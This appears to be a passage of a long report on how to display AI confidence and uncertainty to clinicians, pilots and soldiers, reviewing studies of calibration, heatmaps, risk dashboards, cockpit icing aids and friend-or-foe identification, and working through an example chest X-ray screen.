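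All the participants learned from the same neural network, which was 94% accurate, but each of three groups saw its predictions in a different form. The first group saw the network's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. The second saw recalibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the predicted labels.

Only the group with the overcautious figures became better calibrated, and its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. The novices had started out far too confident. They were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their answers were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. The overcautious figures seem mainly to have taught them to give less extreme answers, rather than to recognise which cells were difficult.

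The test measured what people did after the AI was gone, so its results don't justify putting badly calibrated figures on a working display. A radiologist making a decision about a patient needs the figure that best matches the system's accuracy. But a hospital that uses a very accurate system to train students should not assume that they will learn how sure they ought to be from its near-certain figures.

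### Overall accuracy and similar past cases

Many products come with a single accuracy figure, such as "90% accurate", and operators may use it to decide how much to trust each answer. The evidence that this figure helps them is poor. In face-matching experiments, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found no significant difference in performance among people who were told that an AI's accuracy was high, told it was low, or told nothing. People seemed more likely to accept wrong predictions when they believed accuracy was high, and to dismiss right ones when they believed it was low, but these tendencies could be due to chance.

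The wording of an accuracy figure may matter more than the number. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this with 175 students who classified samples of fictitious tissue. Some were told that an AI was "80% correct", some that it was "20% wrong", and the rest nothing about its accuracy. The two messages give the same information, but the warning about errors made students less likely to pick up the AI's bias. A designer who has to state an overall figure should include the error rate.

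A more basic weakness of overall accuracy is that it is the same for every case. A doctor can't tell from it that the system does worse on X-rays from portable machines, for example.

Alternatively, the display could show how the system performed on similar past cases, such as "right on 14 of 20 similar cases". Because this is a count of real results, the operator can ask to see the cases and judge how similar they are. A hospital would still need to test whether this display leads to better decisions.

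The designer has to decide how many past cases to include. If the system is truly right 70% of the time on one kind of case, a success rate estimated from 20 cases will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 200 cases the error drops to about 3 points, but the extra cases will resemble the new one less closely. The display should show the number of cases and indicate when there are too few. The measure of similarity also needs testing, because software can rate two X-rays as similar when the patients differ in some way that matters.

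The wording of a confidence message should match the source of its number. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's message described the model's record on similar people, but the figure came from the model's own probability. This was reasonable because they had checked that the probabilities matched outcomes very closely. With a badly calibrated model, the same message would present an unsupported estimate as a record of results.

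### Explanations beside the confidence figure

Designers often add an explanation to a confidence figure, hoping operators will notice when the reasoning is weak. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people how much each fact had contributed to the model's answer. Unlike the confidence score, these explanations did not lead people to trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, though only nine people saw them.

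In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, whether those were right or wrong. People's accuracy rose, but the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so accepting more of its answers would have helped in any case.

The effect depends on whether people can check the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with probabilities on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern, and on problems from the logic section of the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right 60% of the time, and each group had 20 people.

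| What people saw | Right on visual puzzles | Right on LSAT problems |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | Not tested |
| AI's answer with probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI's answer with a language model's explanation | 53.5% to 60.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer alone | 53.5% to 60.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's answer with an expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |

On the visual puzzles, no added information clearly helped people more than the AI's answer alone. On the LSAT problems, people did much better with the language model's explanations than with anything else, and were more accurate than the AI. A reader can check a written argument about a logic problem against the text, one step at a time, but a written description of a visual pattern is probably harder to check. Even with the best explanations, people corrected only 47.5% of the AI's errors on the LSAT problems.

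Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In a smaller study of visual puzzles with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues revealed the AI's answer first and the explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. People's confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

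The content of an explanation matters as well as its presence. In the trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But the players also relied on features that were poor signs of a right answer, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question, which a language model can produce even when its answer is wrong.

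People also failed to make full use of the probabilities. On the visual puzzles, those who saw them rejected about a quarter of the AI's right answers. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a simple rule: take the AI's answer when its top probability is well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keep the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%, almost entirely because the rule accepted 95% of the AI's right answers. They calculated this afterwards from the same people's answers, so the rule may not do as well on new ones. The comparison is still useful for any confidence display, because if people using the display do worse than a fixed rule with the same probabilities, their judgment is adding little.

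## Designing the display for clinical use

Clinicians need different things from a confidence display depending on their task. A radiologist looks at one image and decides within minutes, a nurse in intensive care watches many patients whose risks change by the hour, and a neurologist may give a forecast that nobody can check for two years. Researchers have studied displays for all three tasks, but mostly with small groups of clinicians and on past cases.

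### Reading images

A display for software that reads medical images has to show the doctor whether and where to look again, without covering that part of the image. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested one such display with 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists. Each clinician judged whether the skin lesions in 15 pictures were melanomas or harmless moles. They did this three times, at least two weeks apart, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named the features the AI had found, such as grey patterns, and outlined them on the picture. It also showed whether the evidence for them was strong.

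The clinicians hardly reacted to how sure the AI was. On a scale from 1 to 10, their confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 when the AI was sure and 7.69 when it wasn't. In the second round, before they could see how sure the AI was, their confidence for the same two groups of pictures already differed slightly, at 7.54 and 7.47. The wording therefore accounts for only about 0.06 points of the later difference. Their trust in the AI's answer was nearly the same in both cases, at 6.95 and 6.96.

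The wording may not have deserved much more attention than it got. The AI diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two signs of it, but the researchers counted the diagnosis as sure if the AI's confidence in just one feature was above 0.7. A "sure" diagnosis could therefore depend on a second sign that the AI had barely detected. A dermatologist deciding whether to cut out a lesion needs the probability of melanoma, which this display did not give.

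The explanations made clinicians more confident but did not clearly make them more accurate. Clinicians' accuracy was 66.2% when they worked alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and the explanation, though the gain from adding the explanation could be due to chance. The explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%. They also agreed with 68% of the AI's wrong answers, up from 63%, but this increase could also be due to chance.

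*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) reports better results with a percentage. Four radiologists judged 200 breast lesions, all suspicious enough for a biopsy, from cropped mammograms. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by its answer and its certainty from 0 to 100%. They were right 75.0% of the time on their own, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% when they also had the AI's answer and certainty.

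The AI alone was right about 73% of the time, so the radiologists did better with it than either did alone. But the gain was only about six lesions per radiologist, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the certainty figure from that of the AI's answer. The figure seems to have mattered, since all four radiologists said it affected their trust in the answer. They reported changing their minds when certainty reached 70% to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible.

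A radiologist who has learned to change their mind when the AI shows 80% certainty could be making a dangerous mistake outside the experiment. Jungmann and colleagues left out images unlike those the AI was trained on, and used the AI's probability for its chosen answer as its certainty. In a hospital, an unfamiliar image could also get 80%, and the radiologist would have no warning that the AI hadn't been trained on images like it.

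*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented in Chicago in December 2026, that sorts mammograms into three zones. The AI's finding of cancer is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its all-clear is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should disregard the AI and rely on their own judgement. Readers caught 95% of cancers with the zones (the article's summary gives 93%), compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% with no AI.

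These large gains may not carry over to ordinary screening. The test must have contained a very high share of cancers, perhaps around half, because only 66.4% of the readers' all-clears were correct without AI. In ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, readers who missed 38% of cancers would still be right about more than 99% of their all-clears. AUROC also did not differ significantly, so the zones may have made readers more likely to recall women rather than better at telling which women had cancer. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the system needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied populations.

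A zone that looks reliable will still contain some mistakes. In the Dutch study, software decided alone on the mammograms it was certain about, and radiologists read the rest. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman in that study who had an early cancer in her milk ducts. One radiologist saw nothing wrong, another was suspicious, and the screening service recalled her. The AI would not have recalled her, and its uncertainty of 0.57 was low enough to count as certain. Healthcare in Europe describes another woman whom the AI would not have recalled, but its uncertainty was 0.98, so her case would have gone to radiologists. A hospital that adopts such zones should show staff examples of both kinds of error, so that they don't take "certain" to mean "correct".

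Radiologists' preferences are a poor guide to which design to buy. In *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* (2023), ten radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, either without AI or with AI output shown in one of three forms. The form affected how well they did, but they didn't prefer the one that helped them most.

### Why an uncertainty heatmap can mislead

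Doctors may see two kinds of heatmap that look alike. The kind Jungmann and colleagues used shows which parts of the image influenced the prediction. The software makes it by covering one part of the image at a time and measuring how much the prediction changes. An uncertainty heatmap shows where the prediction is uncertain. A doctor who confuses the two could mistake the area that most influenced the prediction for an area of uncertainty.

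An uncertainty heatmap can also make a gap in the training data look like a difficult case. For example, five networks might each estimate the probability that each point in a picture belongs to a mole. The software averages the estimates for each point and colours the point by the entropy of the average, which is highest at 50%.

At one edge, the mole fades gradually into the skin, and all five networks give about 50%. The entropy is 1 bit, so the map is bright red there. At another edge, the mole touches an old scar, and the training pictures contained no scars. Two networks give 100% and three give 0%. The average is 40% and the entropy is 0.97 bits, which is almost the same red.

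The dermatologist can see the scar clearly, but the map marks the edge there in red, as if it were as hard to find as the faded edge. They might reasonably remove a wider margin of skin at the faded edge, but at the scar they should ignore the software and use their own eyes. If they take both red areas as signs of a difficult lesion, they may order a biopsy that the patient doesn't need.

Such mistakes could mostly affect the same patients. Chanda and colleagues note that lesions on the face, palms and soles have their own diagnostic signs, and that some earlier skin datasets contained too few such lesions. Software trained on such data might colour red many ordinary moles on the sole. The map can also err in the opposite direction, showing no uncertainty when all five networks make the same mistake.

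Separate maps for the two kinds of uncertainty would help only if the software could distinguish them. It is safer to give the doctor facts that need no estimate, such as "sole of foot: 12 similar pictures in the training data". A warning that the whole image looks unfamiliar should appear as text outside the map.

Even an accurate heatmap can get in a doctor's way. Dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues complained that heatmaps hid the lesion, forcing them to keep switching back to the original image. The researchers used thin outlines instead. They also tried darkening everything outside the outlines, but the dermatologists objected that this made the rest of the lesion harder to judge. An outline loses detail about which points inside it matter most, so the researchers suggest that a clinical product should let doctors switch between outlines and heatmaps and adjust their transparency.

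### Watching patients at risk

HEART is a system that predicts complications such as kidney failure, stroke and a need for further surgery in patients recovering from heart and chest surgery. It has one view to help intensive care staff decide which patient to see, and another to help them decide what to do for that patient. Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) designed it over 16 months with clinicians and AI experts, as they describe in *The HEART Interface*.

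The view of the whole unit shows a coloured label for each serious risk: red for high, orange for moderate to high, and yellow for moderate. It normally leaves out minimal risks. Otherwise, a unit with 20 patients and five predictions for each would have 100 labels on the screen. If a patient has no raised risks, a banner shows that the system predicts no adverse events, so staff don't have to guess what a blank space means.

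The single-patient view shows each risk as a percentage and a bar. A dot marks the estimate, and a line through it shows the range of uncertainty. If the range spans more than one risk category, the label gets a dashed border. For example, if "high" began at 60%, an estimate of 57% with a range from 50% to 64% would get an orange label with a dashed border.

The unit-wide view also shows a patient whose estimated risk is minimal if the range reaches into the moderate category. This is a good use of uncertainty, because the estimate alone would have hidden that patient. The design reserves colour for risk and shows uncertainty with the border, which avoids the confusion that traffic-light colours for confidence can cause. Dashed lines can make it hard to see where an edge is, but that doesn't matter here because the border doesn't mark a value.

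A unit that copies the design would still have to choose the category limits for each complication, because a 20% risk of stroke may warrant action when a 20% risk of longer ventilation does not. Staff would also need to know how often the true risk, or the observed rate among similar patients, falls within the range. Nourani and colleagues had experts walk through the interface, which can reveal confusing labels. Only a trial on a working unit can show whether staff reach deteriorating patients sooner.

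Much of the uncertainty in HEART's scores comes from missing data, which staff can often fix. Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, found that seeing where the uncertainty came from mattered most for cardiac intensive-care clinicians' trust. A nurse can see from a wide bar that the estimate is poor, but a note such as "No kidney function test for 14 hours" also shows what to do about it.

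SepsisLab predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and also suggests laboratory tests. *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) describes its screen. A solid line shows the patient's past risk, a dashed line shows the expected risk, and a grey band shows the uncertainty. A bar chart above the graph ranks the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty. The designers knew that other kinds of graph give people a more accurate idea of risk, but they wanted clinicians to compare risks over time rather than read exact values.

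The test that reduces uncertainty most isn't always the most useful. Suppose doctors on a unit start antibiotics when the risk of sepsis reaches 30%, and a patient's risk is 50%. Test A would move it to either 35% or 65%, while test B would move it to either 25% or 55%. If the 50% estimate is accurate, test A's two results are equally likely, and test B has about a one-in-six chance of giving the lower one. Test A reduces uncertainty more, but the doctor would give antibiotics after either result. Test B occasionally spares a patient unnecessary treatment. A display that ranks tests should therefore take account of the treatment threshold, as well as how long each result takes to arrive.

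### Forecasting disease years ahead

A forecast of Alzheimer's disease may affect a patient's care, family plans and chance to join a drug trial long before anyone can tell whether it was right. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) studied how to show uncertainty in such forecasts. An AI predicted a patient's condition at the start and after 6, 12 and 24 months, and the display showed each stage as a coloured stripe: green for normal, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's.

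One study compared two ways of showing uncertainty. The binary version had a strip at the side that was black where uncertainty was high and empty where it was low. The continuous version had the same strip but also made the display's stripes darker and duller as uncertainty rose. The first group of participants had 37 people, mostly graduate students, and the second had 10 experts in brain imaging and dementia, including neurologists and AI researchers.

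| Average rating out of 10 | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| General participants: trust during the task | 7.19 | 6.22 |
| General participants: confidence in their decisions | 8.70 | 6.83 |
| General participants: reliability, rated afterwards | 4.87 | 6.92 |
| Experts: reliability, rated afterwards | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Experts: trustworthiness, rated afterwards | 1.8 | 8.2 |

Both groups felt more confident in their decisions with the binary version. The general participants also trusted it more while using it, and some complained that the continuous version looked blurred. But they rated the continuous version as more reliable afterwards, and the experts strongly favoured it on every measure of trust.

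On all four measures, the experts' average ratings for the two versions add up to exactly 10, and the two sets of ratings have the same spread. This would happen if each expert had placed a single mark on a scale between the two versions instead of rating each one separately. The ratings may therefore show which version the experts preferred, not how much they trusted either one.

Experts gave a different forecast for the same patient about a third of the time when the version of the display changed. Reyes and colleagues report 23 changes in 66 comparisons, although 10 experts and six patients should give 60. Some forecasts would probably have changed even if the display had stayed the same. When the four radiologists in the breast-imaging study judged the same lesions twice without AI, each radiologist's two sets of judgments showed only fair to moderate agreement. To measure how much the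 display affects forecasts, researchers would have to show experts some patients twice in the same version.

The study did not measure whether either version led to better forecasts, so it can't show which one a clinic should use. Reyes and colleagues recommend continuous marks for careful assessment and binary ones only for quick sorting, with a reminder that some uncertainty remains. This advice is reasonable, but it is based on what people felt. The experts wanted other evidence. One said that "uncertainty is not a proof of validity" and asked for tests on data from elsewhere.

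The long delay before results makes such tests essential. A neurologist who makes two forecasts a week will have made about 200 before the first 24-month result arrives, and by then the hospital may have replaced the model. In Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment, people learned to correct an overconfident AI within 50 trials, but they saw the answer after each one. A memory clinic can't give neurologists such prompt feedback on new forecasts, so the developer has to provide feedback from patients whose outcomes are already known. For example, the screen could show "of 60 past patients with forecasts like this one, 33 had Alzheimer's two years later".

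### What doctors learn from results

Seeing results immediately doesn't guarantee that doctors will learn from them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes two experiments in which physicians were shown 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other.

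| | Drug that worked | Drug that did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share treated: "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Judged effectiveness out of 100: "highly sensitive" / "less sensitive" | 69.5 / 51 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

The physicians made it harder to see that the drug was useless by giving it to most of the patients labeled "highly sensitive." In the second experiment, they treated about 23 of these 30 patients, and about 16 recovered. About five of the seven untreated patients also recovered, which is a similar rate. The more strongly a physician believes the label, the fewer patients are left untreated for comparison.

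The experiments did not include a confidence display. The researchers point out that the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and may have assumed that someone had already validated the AI. Deferring to it was partly reasonable, but the physicians misjudged how well the drug worked, which they could have learned from the results in front of them. A hospital shouldn't rely on its doctors to notice a faulty label or a poorly calibrated score. It should count the outcomes for each label or level of confidence and show the results with and without treatment side by side.

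### Testing, asking or ignoring

Clinicians who see that a system is unsure can order a test, ask a colleague or carry on as before. The evidence that they will order a test is encouraging. In the study by Cırıl and colleagues, the software's marks led many physicians to order a CT scan for a subtle collapsed lung. SepsisLab builds the choice of test into the screen. But a display can prompt a test only if a suitable one exists, and no quick test will settle whether someone will have Alzheimer's in two years.

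Asking a colleague for a second opinion is already normal practice. All four radiologists in the study by Jungmann and colleagues said they did it in difficult cases, the less experienced ones more often. A display could make this easier with a button that sends the image and a question to a named person. The colleague should read the image before seeing the AI's answer, or the second opinion may repeat the AI's mistake.

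Some clinicians will ignore the warning, as most seem to have done in the skin study. Ignoring it is sometimes right, for instance when the doctor can see that a scar has disrupted the software's analysis. But it may also mean that the display didn't indicate what to do. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on technical details and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on the output in their own work.

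Lack of training may be another reason. Bernards, Pippow and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Visualization in Medical Education*, note that medical schools often neglect to teach students how to read uncertain data, and that many clinicians can't work out the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. They propose a two-day course on where uncertainty comes from, how to visualize it and how to use it at work, with a chatbot that prompts students to ask questions about charts. They don't test whether the course improves decisions.

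### The objection that doubt adds work and legal risk

Clinicians and managers have good reason to worry about the extra work that uncertainty displays create. If a department reads 200 X-rays a day and the software marks 20% of them as uncertain, an extra two minutes on each comes to 80 minutes a day. People also learn to ignore warnings when there are too many. Hekler and Buettner list alert fatigue as one of the main problems with a widely used sepsis model from the company Epic, and they note that physicians tend to reject software that makes them enter data twice.

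One reply is that uncertainty estimates can save work by identifying the cases people don't need to review. In the Dutch mammogram study, radiologists would have had 38% less reading to do. But a hospital gets this saving only if it lets the software decide alone when uncertainty is low, and accepts that the software will sometimes miss a cancer like the one in the 52-year-old woman. If doctors still have to read every image, an uncertainty warning can only add to their work or change the order in which they do it.

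In that case, the department can limit warnings to the cases in which doubt might change the decision, which may be far fewer than all the uncertain ones. If 5% of the 200 X-rays carried a warning instead of 20%, the extra reading would take 20 minutes. The department should also count the time that the warnings save later, for example when a patient doesn't have to return because of a missed collapsed lung.

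A display leaves a record that could be used against a doctor in court. If the screen read "uncertain" and the doctor sent home a patient who then died, a lawyer could ask why the doctor ignored the warning. Doctors might protect themselves by ordering a scan every time, which would expose patients to unnecessary radiation and make the warning useless for deciding who needs a scan.

Hiding the uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. A doctor who follows a wrong answer shown without a warning may also have to explain why, and had less chance of avoiding the mistake. A record can also help a doctor if it shows that they saw the warning, examined the patient again and had a sound reason for their decision. These are arguments rather than findings, and courts in different countries may treat such records differently.

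The hospital is better placed than the individual doctor to reduce the risk. The clinicians Mingels and Penders studied largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support when an AI's output was uncertain or wrong. A hospital can write a policy that sets out what staff should do at each level of confidence, when they may depart from it, and who is accountable for it. A doctor who follows the policy doesn't have to defend the threshold alone.

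### Designing one screen

The opening example, a chest X-ray display with a box and the words "collapsed lung, 87%", shows how these choices fit together. The figures below are illustrative, and a real department would have to set its own.

When a patient is stable enough to wait for a scan, the doctor can send them home, order a CT scan or treat the lung at once. The department's doctors agree that missing a collapsed lung is as bad as 19 unnecessary scans, so they should order a scan when the risk of a collapsed lung is at least 5%. They agree to treat without a scan when the risk is above 90%. A patient who is struggling to breathe gets treatment immediately, whatever the screen shows.

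The developer then calibrates the software on the department's own X-rays, paying most attention to risks near 5%. If 400 X-rays have an average predicted risk of 5%, about 20 should show a collapsed lung, and the measured rate will typically be off by about 1 percentage point. The sample must include patients who went home without a scan, so someone has to check whether they later came back. The developer also tests the software separately on X-rays from portable machines and, in this example, finds too few of them to calibrate it for those machines.

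Because the decision depends on one probability, the screen shows that probability and not a range or a prediction set. It gives the action in words:

| Situation | Message on the screen |
|---|---|
| Risk below 5% | "Collapsed lung: 2%. Below the level for a scan." |
| Risk from 5% to 90% | "Collapsed lung: 12%. Consider CT. Check upper left edge." |
| Risk above 90% | "Collapsed lung: 96%. Treat, or ask a senior doctor to review." |
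| X-ray from a portable machine | "Not assessed: too few portable X-rays tested. Read as usual." |

A thin outline marks the place to check, and the doctor can hide it with one key. The screen has no heatmap, and no red or green that someone could mistake for a sign of the patient's condition. hChestXR's cut-off of 50 would have left an X-ray with a score of 12 unmarked, but this screen prompts a scan. The original 87% also leads to a scan, because it falls just below the level for immediate treatment.

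Before the message appears, the doctor taps "yes", "no" or "unsure". This takes a few seconds and gives the department a record of cases where its doctors and the software disagree. Answering first may also make some doctors slower to change their minds, so the department should try the screen with and without this step. A second button orders the scan and fills in the form, so nobody has to type the patient's details again.

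Finally, the department estimates the extra work. For example, the department might take 100 chest X-rays a day, 8 of which fall between 5% and 90%. If doctors would already have scanned 5 of those 8 patients, the screen adds up to 3 scans a day. If the scanner can't take 3 more, the department could raise the threshold to 8%. But that means treating a missed collapse as only 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, so the doctors who agreed on 19 should decide whether they can accept the change.

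## Designing the display for military and cockpit use

A doctor who sees "Collapsed lung: 12%" can order a scan and wait for the result, but a pilot whose aircraft is picking up ice may have to act within seconds, before anyone knows where the ice is. Ice can stall the wing or the tailplane, the small wing at the back, and the recoveries are nearly opposite, so the wrong one makes the stall worse. The pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back and retracting the flaps.

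McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a live confidence display helps pilots use an automated decision aid. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. One group knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other saw the network's current confidence on a continually updated display.

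The pilots who saw the network's current confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the best evidence for any confidence display, because it comes from professionals and measures stalls rather than trust.

Unlike the people who guessed incomes from census records and gained nothing from a confidence score, the pilots could try another action, and they could soon see from the aircraft whether the first recovery was working. Low confidence may have prompted them to watch for signs that it wasn't. A commander who has launched a missile usually can't try again, so the result applies best to actions that people can reverse.

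### Describing the situation or giving an order

An icing display can show the pilot where the ice is (a status display) or what to do about it (a command display). Sarter compared the two in an earlier experiment with 27 pilots. Accurate information helped pilots handle the ice better with either display. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

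A designer can reasonably have the display name an action when a mistaken action would do little harm. The hospital screen can say "Consider CT" because an unnecessary scan takes some time and exposes the patient to some radiation. The wrong recovery from a stall can crash the aircraft, so in that case the display should describe the situation, state its confidence ("ice on tailplane, low confidence"), and leave the pilot to choose.

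### Friend, enemy or unknown

Armies have developed combat identification systems to help prevent soldiers from shooting their own side. In one design, an interrogator on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to the person in its sights. If that person is a friendly soldier, a transponder on their helmet answers and the rifle shows "friend". If there is no answer, the rifle shows "unknown".

"Unknown" does not mean "enemy". An enemy has no transponder, but neither does a civilian, and a friendly soldier's transponder may have a flat battery or a wall in the way. The chance that an unknown person is an enemy therefore depends on who is in the area as well as on the equipment. Suppose that friendly transponders answer 90% of the time, and that a soldier could meet 100 people in either of two places:

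| | Front line | Town behind the front |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly soldiers | 60 | 80 |
| Enemies | 30 | 5 |
| Civilians | 10 | 15 |
| People who show as "unknown" | 46 | 28 |
| Share of unknowns who are enemies | 65% | 18% |
| Share of unknowns who are friendly | 13% | 29% |

The equipment works equally well in both places, but a soldier who fires at every "unknown" in the town will hit more friendly soldiers than enemies. A display showing "90% reliable" would hide this difference. The soldier needs to know what share of unknowns are enemies. Somebody has to estimate that share for each area and update it as units move.

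Telling soldiers how reliable an identification aid is can help. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated identification task with an aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who weren't.

A briefing goes out of date when the soldier moves from the front line to the town, so the figure may have to appear on the weapon. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) studied showing it as a pie chart or as a random mesh, in which the share of coloured cells represents the proportion. A designer can integrate the figure with the identity, by using the pie chart itself as the mark for "unknown", or show it separately. A separate figure leaves the identity easy to read, but it is easier to ignore, and the soldier has to find and combine two things while aiming. These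 are good reasons to prefer the integrated version for a glance through a rifle sight, as long as the soldier can still tell "friend" from "unknown" at once.

### Uncertain labels in a soldier's headset

The US Army is developing headsets that draw a box around a possible threat and label it. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested such labels in virtual reality with 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29 of them. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 75 or 50 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. Some figures wore the friendly or enemy pattern, and others wore a blend of the two.

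In one condition, the soldiers saw only a box around the figure. In the other two, they also saw an estimate that ran from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", shown as a partly filled bar or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed up to ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

The researchers expected the estimates to improve accuracy, with the dots doing best, but found little evidence that either made a difference overall. The estimates did change the kind of mistake soldiers made about distant figures in pure camouflage:

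| Share of answers that were wrong (pure camouflage) | Box only | Bar | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started near, soldier answered "enemy" | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Started near, soldier answered "friendly" | 34% | 27% | 28% |
| Started far away, soldier answered "enemy" | 18% | 39% | 33% |
| Started far away, soldier answered "friendly" | 38% | 39% | 37% |

When the screen showed only a box, soldiers were careful about calling someone an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to military training in avoiding friendly fire. When the screen also showed an estimate, that caution disappeared for distant figures. The share of "enemy" answers that were wrong rose from about a fifth to a third or more, and in combat each of those errors could mean shooting a friendly soldier.

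The figures are uncertain because the groups of answers were small. The plausible range for "enemy" errors at long distance was 6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots. The range printed for the bar, 1% to 22%, doesn't contain the bar's estimate of 39%, so it is probably a misprint. The direction of the change is still worrying. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the software more when they can't see the target well, but in this simulation the software was least accurate when the target was far away. The soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so many would have decided before the estimate had improved much.

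A designer could show "too far to assess" instead of the estimate until the target is within a range at which tests have shown the estimate to be reliable. Any test of such a headset should count friendly soldiers mistaken for enemies separately from enemies mistaken for friendly soldiers, because the change in this experiment did not show up in overall accuracy.

### Command maps

A commander's map may show dozens of vehicles, each with an uncertain label. The designer can print every probability on the map or show plain dots that reveal the details when the user points at them. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared these two designs on a version of the Tactical Awareness Kit, a military mapping program. The researchers ran a simulated battle in which software identified targets, and they paused it at decision points to assess how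 well users understood the situation.

Users understood the uncertainty best when labels were always visible. The researchers point out that these labels also ensured that people read every relevant probability, which they could miss if they had to point at a dot to see it. The sample was small, the test included only two ways of showing uncertainty, and pausing the battle gave people time to read. A map with 200 labels could also be much harder to use than one with ten. A compromise would be to keep labels visible for targets awaiting a decision and hide the rest.

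Adding text to a display doesn't always help. Chung and Wark (2016), in *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, reviewed earlier research for Australia's defence department. In one target identification task, people did worse when a symbol showing the degree of uncertainty had a written confidence level beside it than with the symbol alone. Chung and Wark suggest that information overload may be the reason. This is compatible with the result for map labels, because the label replaced a hidden figure, while the written confidence level repeated what the symbol already showed. The review also found that static marks generally worked better than animated ones for decisions, and that the displays users preferred didn't always help them.

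Chung and Wark list 11 kinds of uncertainty, and a model's confidence covers only a few of them. A vehicle's position may be precise but six hours old. The report may come from an unreliable source or have been relayed by several people. The map itself may also merge nearby objects into one symbol to reduce clutter, or leave out information that, combined with the rest, would make the map too secret for the system that displays it. A commander who sees an empty valley needs to know whether someone has searched it, so the map should mark places that nobody has observed and places where objects have been merged or information left out.

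Chung and Wark suggest in their review that a command centre could use text for reliable information and a computer-generated character for doubtful information, because people trust information more when they read it than when a character speaks it. This might lower people's trust by about the right amount, but it wouldn't tell them how likely the information was to be wrong or why.

Colours on a military display may also show expected harm rather than confidence. According to Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, the Israeli targeting system Habsora, or "the Gospel", lists targets with coloured indicators of the estimated collateral damage. These estimates are uncertain too. An estimate of 2 civilians in a building could mean "between 1 and 3" after an hour of watching the door, or "between 0 and 30" if it comes from an old census. If both get the same colour,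 the officer can't tell which strike needs another look. Printing the range and its source ("0 to 30, census only") would show the difference.

### Summaries for intelligence analysts

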